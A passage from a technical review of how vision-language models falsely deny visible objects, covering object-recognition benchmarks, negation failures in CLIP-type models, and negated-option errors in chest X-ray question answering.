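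COCO's labelling mistakes could be a particular problem for ORIC-Bench. A wrong label, such as "suitcase" for a bag in an office, often looks like an object that doesn't fit the scene, so a procedure that searches for unlikely objects may collect wrong labels too. Li, Ling and colleagues checked 150 questions about present objects and found only 3 errors. They also had people answer 200 of the benchmark's questions. Against those human answers, Qwen3-VL-8B's false-denial rate was 23.5%, close to its 25.5% on the full benchmark. Most of the denials therefore seem to be real, unlike on POPE, where correcting the labels removed more than half of the apparent denials for some models.

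In the same check, the checkers rated 82 of the 150 present objects as strongly out of place and 65 as borderline. Many of the benchmark's objects are only a little surprising because COCO has few photographs with mismatches as strong as a train in an office.

### Training on 600 unlikely objects

If models deny unlikely objects because they rely too much on the scene, practice on such objects might help. Li, Ling and colleagues tried this with Qwen3-VL-8B, using reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. They trained it on 300 questions about present objects and 300 about absent ones, from photographs that are not in the benchmark. The model wrote eight replies to each question. A reply earned one point for the right yes or no and another for following the required format, which puts the reasoning before the answer. Training then made replies that scored above the average for that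 question more likely.

The overall score improved, but denials barely declined:

| Qwen3-VL-8B | Recall on present objects | Fabrication rate | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 74.55% | 15.3% | 1.68 | 0.18 |
| Asked to reason step by step, no training | 74.72% | 17.7% | 1.59 | 0.13 |
| After training | 75.92% | 10.2% | 1.98 | 0.28 |

After training, the model denied about 14 fewer objects per 1,000 present and fabricated about 51 fewer per 1,000 absent. The smaller drop in denials is surprising at first, because the model had made more denials than fabrications before training and so had more room to improve on them. The reward doesn't explain the difference, since it penalized a wrong no exactly as much as a wrong yes.

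The last two columns suggest that the model became better at telling present from absent objects, but that its criterion also became stricter, which cancelled most of the benefit for present objects. With the new sensitivity and the old criterion, recall would have risen to about 79%, and the fabrication rate would still have fallen, to about 12%. The pattern was similar on the 200 questions with human answers, where recall rose from 76.5% to 78.5% on present objects and from 80.75% to 88.75% on absent ones.

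Li, Ling and colleagues also report that F1 rose from 87.48% to 90.49% on a sample of 200 AMBER questions and barely changed on a sample from HallusionBench. Neither score shows whether the model made fewer false denials. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a small amount of training can improve object recognition in odd scenes, but poor evidence that it stops false denial.

### An extra leg or an extra stripe

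Expectations can also come from the object itself. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) altered pictures of familiar things, for example by adding a fifth leg to a puma or a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo, and asked models to count the legs or stripes. A model that answers that the puma has four legs denies a leg that is visible in the picture.

Vo and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, all from the first half of 2025. The five models named and counted everything correctly in unaltered pictures. When shown 91 animals with an extra leg, they gave the right number only 2.12% of the time. Across all seven kinds of picture, which also included flags, chessboards, game boards, optical illusions and patterned grids, they were right 17.05% of the time and gave the expected wrong answer 75.70% of the time. The researchers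 report similar behaviour in GPT-5 and Grok 4. Some of these errors are not false denials, because some of the alterations removed something, such as a chess piece or a star on a flag.

Vo and colleagues also asked yes/no questions, such as "Is this an animal with 4 legs?", and counted no as the right answer when the animal had five. The models were right about altered pictures only 25.11% of the time. The question is arguably ambiguous, because a puma is an animal with four legs even if this one has five. The models did even worse on the counting questions, which avoid that ambiguity. A general tendency to say no cannot explain the yes/no errors, because the models denied the extra leg by answering yes.

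More recent models do better on a newer test, but they still make the same mistake. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid et al., 2026) tested 16 models, including Claude Sonnet 5 from June 2026 and GPT-5.6 Luna from July. It used 554 generated pairs of pictures, each with a normal version and one in which some part appeared an unusual number of times, and the models chose the count from four numbers. They were right about 91.6% of the normal pictures and 49.5% of the altered ones. The majority answer from people, who saw each picture for only a few seconds, was right for 98.9% and 97.5%. When models got an altered picture wrong, they chose the usual number 77% of the time.

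Current models seem more likely to fill in a missing part than to overlook an extra one. *CounterCount* separates additions from removals. When parts were added, giving the usual number meant denying something visible, and the models did so 22% to 36% of the time, depending on how many parts were extra. When parts were removed, giving the usual number meant reporting something that wasn't there, and they did so 64% to 67% of the time. Luo and colleagues found the same imbalance in October 2026 with their erased parts.

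Even so, a rate of 22% to 36% is far above the few per cent that Luo and colleagues measured for ordinary parts. It is also far below the rate for legs in 2025, but that is weak evidence of progress, because *CounterCount* includes some additions that are much more obvious than a fifth leg, such as a giraffe with five heads, and always lists the right number among the options.

The expectation appears to come mostly from recognising the thing in the picture. When Alzahrani and colleagues replaced specific names in the question with general ones, such as "parrot" with "animal", the results hardly changed. When they blurred everything except the parts to be counted, accuracy on altered pictures rose by 4.3 points on average. When Vo and colleagues removed the background or, for animals, most of the body, accuracy rose from 17.05% to 38.14%, and the share of expected wrong answers fell from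 75.70% to 35.12%.

Simple warnings help only a little. When Alzahrani and colleagues told the models that some images were digitally altered and to count only what they saw, average accuracy rose from 49.5% to 53.8%. Letting four of the models reason before answering added 3.8 points. In Vo and colleagues' tests, asking the models to double-check their answers added 2.7 points.

A closer view of the altered part doesn't reliably help either. In *Seeing What Is Actually There* (July 2026), Sun, Tu and colleagues tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and six open models on original and altered pictures. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 78.3% on the originals to 46.7% on the altered versions, and Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 70.7% to 46.6%. These figures probably overstate the problem in everyday use, because the prompts stated what is normally true before asking about the picture. Sun and colleagues then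 added crops and enlarged views of the relevant part. These helped GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, but several of the open models benefited little or did worse.

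## What goes wrong when the question or the answer contains a negation?

A negation can make a model falsely deny the presence of an object it detects without difficulty. This is easiest to see in CLIP-type models, whose affirmation bias leads them to rate the caption "no dog" as a good match for a photograph of a dog.

Suppose the model has to pick the true caption for a photograph that shows a dog and no cat. The scores below are invented:

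| Caption | True? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "This image does not include a cat" | yes | 0.19 |
| "This image includes a cat" | no | 0.20 |
| "This image includes a cat but not a dog" | no | 0.26 |
| "This image does not include a dog" | no | 0.29 |

The model picks the last caption, which says there is no dog. Captions that mention a dog score well and captions that mention only a cat score badly, with or without a "not". The true caption scores lowest because it names something that isn't in the picture. Random guessing would be right a quarter of the time, but a model that ignores "not" gets every question of this kind wrong. Despite its name, affirmation bias can therefore make a model choose denials.

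### NegBench

Alhamoud and colleagues built NegBench to measure this bias. It has 79,000 examples in 18 variations, covering photographs, videos and chest X-rays. For each picture, they list some visible things and some that are absent but often appear alongside them. They put these into templates such as "This image includes A but not B", and a language model rephrases the sentences to read more naturally.

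In the multiple-choice task, the model picks one of four captions, as in the invented example. Most of the CLIP-type models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing, and the best result was 39%, by the original CLIP on COCO photographs. Accuracy differed greatly between types of question. On photographs from VOC2007, which covers 20 kinds of object, CLIP was right 82% of the time when the true caption was a plain affirmation and 3% of the time when it was a negation. A model that couldn't read "not" and guessed would get about 25%, so something drew CLIP to the wrong captions. Most of the models often chose captions that denied a visible object.

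Alhamoud and colleagues compared versions of CLIP with 86 million to 632 million parameters and found that the larger ones did no better. Two newer designs, SigLIP and AIMV2, didn't beat the older designs. Medical models have a similar weakness, and *CXR-ContraBench* (2026) studies how those that write answers tend to choose negated options.

In the retrieval task, the model searches a collection for the picture that fits a query, such as an ordinary caption followed by "There is no x in the image". CLIP ranked the right COCO photograph among its top five for 54.8% of the ordinary captions and 48.0% of the negated ones. The drop is small because a model that ignores the "no" can still find the picture from the rest of the caption, and the added sentence does harm only by mentioning something the picture lacks.

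The drops were larger on 10,000 pairs of generated images in which only one image contains a certain object. NegCLIP, which has extra training on sentence structure, lost 23.0 points, and ConCLIP, which was trained specifically on negation, lost 18.0.

### Why CLIP learns so little about "no"

People seldom write captions about what a picture lacks. Kang, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *What "Not" to Detect*, report that negation words make up about 0.08% of the words in LAION-400M, a large collection of captioned images from the web, and 0.04% in the caption collection Flickr30k. They compare this with 13.76% in scientific papers and 22.23% in Conan Doyle's stories. Those last two figures are almost certainly shares of sentences, not words, since negations don't make up a fifth of the words in any readable text. The gap is still large, because if LAION-400M captions average ten words, only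 about one in 125 contains a negation.

Even the negated captions in the training data give CLIP little reason to learn what "not" means. Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues (2026), in *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models*, trace this to the way CLIP learns from batches of image-caption pairs. The part of the training loss that comes from image $i$ is

$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s_{ij}}}$$

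where $s_{ij}$ is the score of image $i$ with caption $j$, multiplied by a constant, and $N$ is the number of captions in the batch. The loss is close to zero when the image's own caption scores far above all the others.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a photograph's caption, "a dog not on a leash", scores 25, and the other 999 captions in the batch, which are about unrelated things such as cakes and trains, score 10 each. The loss is then about 0.0003, so the model has almost nothing left to learn from this example, and it only had to recognise the dog. If the batch also contained "a dog on a leash" and the model scored that caption 25 as well, the loss would be $\log 2$, or about 0.69, and the model could reduce it only by using the word "not". Sammani and colleagues point out that two such captions rarely appear in the same batch, even when batches are very large. A model can therefore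 do well in training by treating a caption as an unordered collection of nouns and other content words.

They also mention a geometric limit. CLIP represents each image and each caption with one vector, which makes it hard to represent objects, their attributes, their positions and negation all at once. For example, the vector for a photograph of a dog on a rug would have to be close to the vectors for "no cat", "no train" and "no sink", which are all true captions, but far from the vector for "no dog".

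Text encoders can represent negation, however. Alhamoud and colleagues wrote 24 plain and 24 negated captions for each of several objects and plotted the vectors that different models produced for them. CLIP's vectors for the two kinds of caption overlapped. An encoder trained only on text separated the plain captions from the negated ones, and also separated the captions by object. ConCLIP separated negated captions from plain ones but gave all the negated captions nearly the same vector, so "no dog" and "no cat" became hard to distinguish.

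### Training on synthetic negations

If the problem is a shortage of negated captions, adding them should help. Alhamoud and colleagues started with about 10 million captioned images. They used a language model to suggest objects that would fit each scene but were absent, checked with an object detector that they were absent, and then had the language model write about 30 million captions mentioning their absence. They also made a second set of about 40 million captions, with one true caption and three similar but false ones for each image, to supply the near-identical captions that ordinary batches lack.

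The table shows how CLIP did on COCO after training on different data. The retrieval columns give the percentage of queries for which the right picture was in the top five.

| Additional training data | Retrieval, ordinary captions | Retrieval, negated captions | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8 | 48.0 | 39.2 |
| Ordinary captions | 58.8 | 54.5 | 34.7 |
| Negated captions | 58.5 | 57.8 | 47.3 |
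| Negated captions and multiple-choice sets | 54.2 | 51.9 | 54.4 |

Training on negated captions improved negated retrieval by 9.8 points, but about two thirds of that gain also appeared when the model trained on the same images with ordinary captions. Only the remaining 3.3 points can be credited to the negations. The multiple-choice results are better evidence that negated captions help, because ordinary captions made CLIP worse on that task while negated ones made it better. Adding the multiple-choice sets to the training data brought the largest gain but made retrieval somewhat worse. Even then, the model chose the wrong caption nearly half the time.

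### Problems with the retrieval scores

Sammani and colleagues argue that such retrieval scores are a poor measure of whether a model understands negation. COCO contains many photographs of kitchens with no people in them, but the test accepts only one as the answer to a query for a kitchen with no person, so a model that returns any of the others gets no credit. A test that checks only that the unwanted object is missing can have the opposite problem and accept wrong images. When asked for a kitchen with no fridge, ConCLIP returned pictures of toilets, which would pass such a test because they contain no fridge.

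They therefore asked a VLM that writes answers two questions about each retrieved picture. The first is whether the picture fits the rest of the query, and the second is whether it shows the unwanted object. A picture passes only if the VLM answers yes to the first and no to the second.

When NegBench's COCO queries were rescored with Qwen3-VL-32B as the judge, CLIP's top picture matched the description and lacked the unwanted object for 40.3% of the queries. The model that Alhamoud and colleagues had trained on negated data reached 43.8%, and NegCLIP reached 53.1%. NegCLIP led mostly because it was better at matching the rest of the description, which has little to do with negation. CLIP's top picture fitted the rest of the query 47.2% of the time, so about 85% of the fitting pictures also lacked the unwanted object. The same calculation gives 86% for NegCLIP and 88% for the model trained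 on negated data. A model that ignores "no" altogether would presumably still satisfy most of these negations by chance.

The judge may also pass a picture that should fail, by wrongly marking the unwanted object as absent. Qwen3-VL-8B, another judge in this work, marked about a quarter of the present objects on ORIC-Bench as absent, so this error could be common when an object is small or out of place.

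### Negation as a direction

CLIP may hold more information about negation than its scores reflect. Sammani and colleagues took 4,000 COCO captions, had a language model write a negated version of each, and recorded the vectors that CLIP's text encoder computes at every layer. They then trained a linear classifier, which takes a weighted sum of the numbers in a vector, to tell the negated captions from the originals. In all three CLIP models they tested, the classifier was at least 99% accurate at the fourth layer.

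So the text encoder captures whether a caption contains a negation. But the classifier could succeed just by detecting a word such as "no" or "without", so its success doesn't show that the encoder captures what the word applies to. To handle "a dog but no leash", CLIP also has to connect the "no" with the leash.

The classifier's weights form a vector $w$ that points from plain captions towards negated ones. Sammani and colleagues used it to change CLIP's calculations while the model was running, without retraining it. At each layer they replaced the caption's vector $h$ with

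$$h' = (1-\alpha)\,h + \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{w}{\lVert w\rVert}$$

which moves $h$ a little towards negation without letting it grow or shrink much. The best value of $\alpha$ was 0.13, and larger shifts began to damage the rest of the caption's meaning.

They tested this by searching 25,000 photographs with 900 short queries, such as one for a supermarket scene with a shopping cart but no cashier. With Qwen3-VL-32B as the judge, their method raised the share of queries for which the top picture passed from 44.9% to 54.3%, compared with 53.1% for the model trained on millions of negated captions. With the two smaller judges, the trained model was slightly ahead on this measure, for example by 55.9% to 53.7%, although Sammani and colleagues conclude that their method beat all the others. Their method led under every judge when only one of the top five pictures had to be suitable. It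 is impressive that an adjustment learned from 4,000 pairs of captions, with no images, can compete with training on millions of captions.

Sammani and colleagues have less evidence on unusual scenes, which they tested with only ten queries, such as "a giraffe but not outdoors". CLIP's top picture was right for six queries and the adjusted CLIP's for eight. NegCLIP and the model trained on millions of negated captions each got five right, and ConCLIP got none. Sammani and colleagues suggest that training on synthetic negations makes models less robust, but two of the three models trained this way got only one fewer right than CLIP. ConCLIP's failure is much clearer, and it fits with that model giving all negated captions nearly the same vector.

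Kang and colleagues instead change the input in detectors, which are models that draw boxes around objects that fit a description. A detector may mark the same people for "person with skateboard" and "person without skateboard", and the token for "not" has little influence on its later calculations. Kang and colleagues merge that token with the words it modifies, so that "not lying" becomes a single vector in which "not" has double weight. They also train the detector on captions with many negations.

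For the detector Grounding DINO, average precision (a score out of 100 that combines finding the right objects with avoiding wrong ones) rose from 22.5 to 29.7 on descriptions of something absent. It also rose from 20.1 to 26.4 on descriptions without a negation, so most of the gain may reflect better detection in general. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a VLM that writes answers, gained 4.3 points on descriptions without a negation and 1.4 on negated ones.

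### Negated questions to models that write answers

A VLM that writes answers contains a language model, which has usually learned from ordinary text full of negations. That helps, but language models have trouble with negation too. In *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models*, Seo, Moon and Lim (2025) had three small language models judge, without images, whether statements were faithful to the facts. The models did worse on negated statements in 17 of 18 comparisons.

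NegVQA, a test by Zhang and colleagues, measures how negating a question about an image affects models' answers. They used GPT-4o to negate questions from existing tests, which produced 7,379 questions with two options each. Negating a question swapped its right and wrong answers. They checked 100 of the new questions by hand and found that 97 were correct.

All 20 models tested did worse on the negated questions, by 29.7 points on average. The best model, Qwen2-VL-72B, fell from 92.2% to 72.7%. People scored 89% on a sample of 100 questions, and most of their errors were on questions requiring specialist knowledge.

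Because the two options swap roles, it is possible to estimate how often a model ignored the negation. Let $a$ be its accuracy on the original questions and $q$ the share of negated questions in which it takes account of "not". In the remaining questions it answers the original question, so it is right only when it would have got the original wrong:

$$\text{accuracy on negated questions} = q\,a + (1-q)(1-a)$$

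For Qwen2-VL-72B this gives a $q$ of about 0.77, as if the model had missed the negation in nearly a quarter of the questions. This estimate is rough because it assumes that negation causes no other difficulty.

The formula also helps explain a hint of a U-shaped pattern that Zhang and colleagues found in some model families, where accuracy on negated questions fell as models grew, then rose at the largest sizes. Suppose a model takes account of "not" in only 30% of questions. If a larger version improves from 60% to 80% on the original questions but handles negation no better, its accuracy on the negated ones falls from 46% to 38%, because when it ignores "not" it more often gives the correct answer to the original question, which is wrong for the negated one. A still larger model that scores 90% on the originals and takes account of "not" 80% of the time would score 74% on the negated questions.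 Zhang and colleagues give much the same explanation and suggest that models see too few negations in training, since only 1.1% of the conversations used to tune LLaVA contain "not".

NegVQA is not a direct test of false denial, because many of its questions are about things like who did not write a book. But a model that ignores the "not" in "Which of these is not in the picture?" will name something visible, and that answer means the thing is absent.

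The models in NegVQA are now old, but newer ones still have trouble with negated wording. Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues (2026), in *NegT2IBench*, used VLMs to check whether 600 generated images followed their instructions, and compared the models' verdicts with people's. They asked some of the questions in two forms, such as "Is the bench wooden?" and "Is the bench non-wooden?". They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, scaled so that 0 is no better than chance and 100 is perfect agreement.

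All eight VLMs agreed less with people when the questions contained negations, with losses of 1.3 to 18.8 points. Qwen3-VL-32B fell from 74.3 to 66.5 and InternVL3.5-38B from 69.5 to 52.6, so using a larger model did not reliably prevent the loss. The judges in Sammani and colleagues' work avoid this problem because they are asked whether the unwanted object is present.

### A model that always said "yes"

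Erol (2026), in *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, tested two models on things they had already described correctly, at least by the study's criterion. Erol asked whether it was true that the thing was "NOT shown in this image", so the right answer was always no. SmolVLM2-500M, a model small enough for a phone, answered yes on all 100 COCO trials. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which has about 15 times as many parameters, answered yes on 14. On 100 trials from another collection, VQAv2, SmolVLM2-500M answered yes on 98 and Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 51.

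Erol interprets this to mean that the small model processed the question as if the "NOT" were absent. That may be right, but a model that says yes to every question would produce the same 100%. Erol acknowledges that the small model may also have had trouble following a complicated instruction, and that the experiment lacks a control question to test this.

The criterion for a correct description is also weak. A COCO caption counted as correct if it shared a single word of three or more letters with a human caption, so "a man riding a horse" would pass for a picture of a man on a bicycle. The negated question then apparently contained the model's whole caption, not just an object's name. If the caption was wrong, "yes, that is not shown" could be a reasonable reply. The VQAv2 trials have a different problem. The right answer to many VQAv2 questions is "yes" or a number, and it makes little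 sense to ask whether "yes" is shown in an image.

The scoring could also count false denials as correct. It accepted any reply with the letters "no" in its first 20 characters, so "It is not shown" would pass. This can't explain the small model's result, but it may have hidden some denials by the larger one.

Pairs of questions with opposite meanings can show whether a model ignores negation or just tends to say yes, as long as some of them are about absent things. The table shows the answers that different models would give about a photograph with a dog and no cat:

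| | "Is there a dog?" | "Is it true that there is no dog?" | "Is there a cat?" | "Is it true that there is no cat?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | yes | no | no | yes |
| Model that ignores "no" | yes | yes | no | no |
| Model that always says yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Model that misses the dog | no | yes | no | yes |

The two questions about the dog identify the model that missed it, but only the questions about the cat separate the model that ignores "no" from the one that always says yes. Erol asked only the negated question about something visible, and all three faulty models would answer yes to it.

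### How often models contradict themselves

The contradiction rate is the share of pairs, each a statement and its negation, for which the model gives the same answer to both. A consistent model scores 0%, and one that chooses each answer by coin flip scores about 50%.

Huang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Human Cognitive Benchmarks Reveal Foundational Visual Gaps in MLLMs*, calculated this rate for 39 models, including some released in 2026. The pairs of statements come from three psychology tests in which the model judges whether two shapes, two pieces of a map or two views of a cube match. One statement in each pair has the form "A matches B" and the other "A differs from B". The results are only indirect evidence about false denial, because no statement is about whether something is present and "differs" is the opposite of "matches" rather than a grammatical negation.

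| Model | Shapes (64 pairs) | Maps (48 pairs) | Cubes (84 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 9.38% | 8.33% | 4.76% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 6.25% | 0.00% | 16.67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 31.25% | 14.58% | 28.92% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 87.50% | 89.58% | 84.52% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Huang and colleagues write that GPT-5.5 and Gemini-3.1-Pro both contradict themselves less than 10% of the time. That is true of GPT-5.5 on all three tests, but Gemini-3.1-Pro contradicted itself on a sixth of the cube pairs. The 87% they give for Gemini-2.5-Pro is about its average over the three tests.

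A rate that far above 50% can't come from guessing. Huang and colleagues conclude from Qwen2.5-VL-72B's rate of 100% that it gave the same answer whatever the image showed. But the rate would also be 100% if the model treated "differs from" as "matches", even if its answers varied from image to image. Distinguishing between these explanations would require knowing how often the model said yes to pairs that matched and to pairs that didn't.

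A low contradiction rate doesn't mean that the answers are right, either. If a model answers that two identical shapes don't match and then that they differ, its answers are consistent but both wrong. GPT-5.5 gave contradictory answers to only 4 of the 84 cube pairs, but it answered all four versions of the question correctly for just 24 of the 42 cube problems. So in at least 14 problems, it made a mistake without contradicting itself on either pair.

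The best models have become more consistent. GPT-4o, from 2024, contradicted itself on 39% of the cube pairs, and GPT-5.5 on 5%. Progress has been uneven, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini-3.1-Pro both came out in early 2026 but contradict themselves at very different rates. It is unclear whether the improvement extends to questions such as "Is the dog missing?", because the experiments with negated wording tested older or smaller models.

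## Why do medical models answer "No consolidation" when it is visible?

Some VLMs choose "No consolidation" when asked which finding is present on a chest X-ray, even when the X-ray shows consolidation. (Consolidation is lung tissue filled with fluid or other material instead of air, and looks white on an X-ray.) "No consolidation" can't be right, because the question asks for a finding that is present. *CXR-ContraBench*, a benchmark from May 2026, calls this error negated-option attraction. Unlike NegBench, it focuses on models that write answers.

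In a sample item, the question is "Which of the following findings is present on this chest X-ray study?" Option A is "Consolidation", option B is "No consolidation", and option C is "Atelectasis" (collapse of part of a lung). The radiologist's report describes patchy white areas in the lower right lung, and the right answer is A. MedGemma, a medical VLM from Google, chose B.

### How often models chose the negation

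The main test has 235 questions about 82 X-ray studies from CheXpert. The answer choices for each question are a visible finding, its negation and another finding. The counts in the last column follow from the published accuracies.

| Model | Accuracy | Chose "No X" | Chose the other finding, or gave no usable answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30.21% | 153 | 11 |
| MedGemma-4B | 31.49% | 153 | 8 |
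| CheXagent | 37.87% | 7 | 139 |
| MedGemma-27B | 51.91% | 105 | 8 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 56.60% | 27 | 75 |
| GPT-4o | 62.55% | 25 | 63 |
| LLaVA-Med | 74.04% | 0 | 61 |

MedGemma-4B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose the negation on 65% of the questions, about twice the rate of random guessing. LLaVA-Med, a medical version of LLaVA, never chose it. All seven models date from 2025 or earlier.

How often a model chose a negated option is a better guide to false denial than its accuracy, because the third option may often be true as well. Of CheXpert's 200 validation studies, 132 qualified for a companion test that required one visible finding and one absent one, but only 82 qualified for this test, probably because it required two visible findings. If so, many of CheXagent's 139 other answers may have named something visible, but the benchmark marked them wrong.

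The researchers repeated the test with 135,754 questions from 59,173 other CheXpert studies. MedGemma-4B chose the negation in 62.6% of them and Qwen2.5-VL-7B in 65.3%, so the first result was not due to a small sample. But both tests use the same format, so any flaw in the format would affect both results.

The true finding always had the same position in the list, so a model's preference for certain positions could have raised or lowered the number of denials. The researchers shuffled the options only in the companion test, which asks which finding is absent. There, MedGemma-4B's negated choices fell from 351 to 256 out of 507, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B's fell from 504 to 420. Position therefore had some effect, but most of the negated choices remained.

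Position also can't explain why MedGemma-4B's answers varied so much by finding. The published percentages imply that it chose "No consolidation" in all 31 questions about visible consolidation, but "No atelectasis" in only 7 of 62. Qwen2.5-VL-7B instead denied atelectasis more often (58%) than consolidation (42%). Both models always denied pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall), but there were only two questions about it.

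The exact wording mattered too. MedGemma-4B chose the negated option 153 times out of 235 when it was worded "No X", 215 times when it was worded "No evidence of X", a phrase common in radiology reports, and 124 times when it was worded "X is not present". Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose "X is not present" most often, 188 times. The most frequently chosen wording therefore differed between the two models, and the word "No" alone doesn't explain why they chose negated options.

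### Attraction to the wording, or failure to see the finding?

As with "dog" and "no dog", a model that misses the consolidation will naturally choose "No consolidation". To explain how a model could choose it even after detecting the consolidation, the researchers split the score of each option into two parts:

$$f(I,q,o) = u(I,q,c) + v(I,q,c,\rho)$$

$I$ is the image, $q$ the question and $o$ the option. $u$ measures the support for $c$, the finding that the option mentions, and $v$ is an extra preference for the option's form $\rho$, which is plain or negated. In the paper's invented example, the true finding has a support of 5.0. The plain form adds 0.3, for a total of 5.3, and the negated form adds 1.2, for a total of 6.2. The third option gets only 3.8, so the model favours the right finding but selects its negated form.

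This account is possible, but the formula can't confirm it. Because $v$ also depends on the image, the same numbers could come from a model that based its answer of "No consolidation" on the X-ray.

A control experiment gives better evidence. For 210 of the questions, the researchers replaced the answer options with the true finding and two absent findings, all in plain form.

| Model | Accuracy with "No X" offered | Accuracy without it | Chose "No X" when offered |
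|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | 30.00% | 56.67% | 139 of 210 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30.00% | 46.19% | 136 of 210 |
| MedGemma-27B | 50.95% | 60.95% | 95 of 210 |
| GPT-4o | 62.38% | 45.71% | 20 of 210 |

MedGemma-4B denied visible findings seven times as often as GPT-4o, but it was better at identifying them without the negation. The difference in their denial rates must therefore come mostly from how the two models treat the negated option, not from GPT-4o being better at reading X-rays.

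Most of GPT-4o's drop in accuracy probably comes from having more plausible options in the control. A model that rejects every option beginning with "No" has two options left in the original test, so it gets half the questions right by guessing. In the control, it has three plausible options and gets a third right. This difference would lower a guessing model's accuracy by about 17 points, the same as GPT-4o's drop. GPT-4o did somewhat better than guessing, so this probably doesn't explain the whole drop. LLaVA-Med's 74% in the original test could also be largely due to avoiding negations, but the researchers didn't include that model in the control.

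The control can also give a rough idea of how many denials concerned findings that a model was able to recognise. Suppose a model recognises the visible finding in a share $k$ of the questions and guesses evenly among the three options in the rest:

$$\text{accuracy without "No X"} = k + \frac{1-k}{3}$$

For MedGemma-4B, $k$ is 0.35. If its 139 negated choices were no harder than the other questions, it could recognise the finding in about 49 of them. In those cases, it seems to have chosen the negated option because of the wording or position of the options. In the other 90, it may have missed the finding, or the wording may still have influenced its choice. By the same calculation, Qwen2.5-VL-7B could recognise the finding in about a fifth of its negated choices, and MedGemma-27B in about two fifths.

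These are only estimates, because choosing the most likely of three findings is easier than deciding whether one is present. The published totals also show only that MedGemma-4B picked the right finding in the control for between 48 and 119 of the 139 questions where it had chosen the negation. Guessing would give about 46.

MedGemma-4B's choice of "No X" seems to have depended little on the X-ray. It chose "No X" for 65% of visible findings in the main test and 69% of absent findings in the companion test. GPT-4o chose it for 11% of visible findings and 93% of absent ones, as if it were picking a true statement from the list. The benchmark counts "No X" as an error in the companion test because the expected answer is the name of the absent finding, but "No X" is true there, so it isn't a false denial. The comparison between the tests is only suggestive, because the word "absent" in the companion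 question may itself make models more likely to choose "No X".

### What a reasoning prompt changed

The researchers also tried chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model works through steps before answering. They told the model to identify whether the question was about presence or absence, which option named the finding, and which option negated it. For a question about presence, they told it to choose the option that named the finding and avoid the negated one.

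MedGemma-4B still chose the negation 122 times out of 235, down from 153, and its accuracy rose from 31.49% to 42.98%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B improved more, from 153 negated choices to 57, and its accuracy rose to 54.47%. Because the prompt revealed the rule, the improvement doesn't show that reasoning helped the models examine the X-ray. More surprisingly, MedGemma-4B failed to follow an explicit instruction in about half of the questions. LLaVA-Med, which had initially made no false denials, fell to 68.09% accuracy.

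Showing the models three solved examples before each question didn't help either. MedGemma-4B then chose the negation 160 times and Qwen2.5-VL-7B 150 times.

### A repair that never looks at the X-ray

*CXR-ContraBench* comes with a program that corrects the models' answers. It changes a negated answer, such as "No consolidation", to "Consolidation" only if the question clearly asks about presence or absence, the model chose the only negated option, and the options also include the same finding without the "No".

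This raises MedGemma-4B's accuracy from 31.49% to 96.60%, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's from 30.21% to 95.32%, and GPT-4o's from 62.55% to 73.19%. The program never examines the X-ray, but every replacement is correct because the negated option always names the true finding. MedGemma-4B's new score is its 74 correct answers plus the 153 negated ones the program replaced, out of 235.

In a hospital, nobody knows beforehand whether a negated finding is present. Suppose the options were "Consolidation", "Pneumothorax" and "No pneumothorax", and the patient had consolidation but no pneumothorax. If a model chose "No pneumothorax", the program would change this true answer to "Pneumothorax", which is false and could lead to unnecessary treatment. The repair helps count one kind of error in this benchmark, but it doesn't distinguish false denials from true ones.

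Fine-tuning has a similar problem. After training on 4,000 questions in the same format, both MedGemma-4B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 100%. The researchers warn that the models may have learned only the format. If the third option is usually visible too, the X-ray can't show which of the two findings the benchmark counts as correct, so a perfect score has to come from the format.

The format also limits how much the problem matters in practice, because few ordinary questions pair a finding with its own negation, and a clinician would have little reason to ask one that does. In 30,000 ordinary questions from ReXVQA, a large set of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays, the program found only 51 of MedGemma-4B's answers to change.

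### Direct questions about a finding

Clinicians are more likely to ask whether a particular finding is present. Wang and Li (2026), in *HalluCXR*, asked six models such questions about 856 X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of X-rays and reports. In 79% of the questions, the finding was present in the X-ray, according to labels a program extracted from the radiologists' reports.

Qwen2-VL answered yes for only 20.8% of the present findings and correctly answered no for 88.8% of the absent ones. That gives a $d'$ of about 0.4 and a criterion of about 1.0, which means that it could barely tell present from absent findings and usually answered no to both. The questions had no negated option, so a medical question can produce a false-denial rate of about four in five without one.

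Gemini 3 Flash and LLaVA-NeXT had the opposite bias, answering yes almost regardless of what the X-ray showed. GPT-5.1's published error rate and balanced accuracy imply that it denied about a third of the findings that were present and reported about a fifth of those that were absent. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, the newest general-purpose models in any of these medical tests, date from late 2025.

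### Missed findings in written reports

Writing a report is a more realistic task because the model must decide what to mention. *Comparative Evaluation of Generative AI Models for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested five medical VLMs on X-rays of 478 emergency patients with fever or breathing problems. The study checked the reports against a CT scan each patient had on the same day. Three chest radiologists also rated the reports without knowing who or what had written them. In the table, pleural effusion is fluid around the lungs.

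| Report written by | Found pleural effusion | Reported it wrongly | Found lung opacity | Reported it wrongly | Ratings of "unacceptable" for a clinically significant miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
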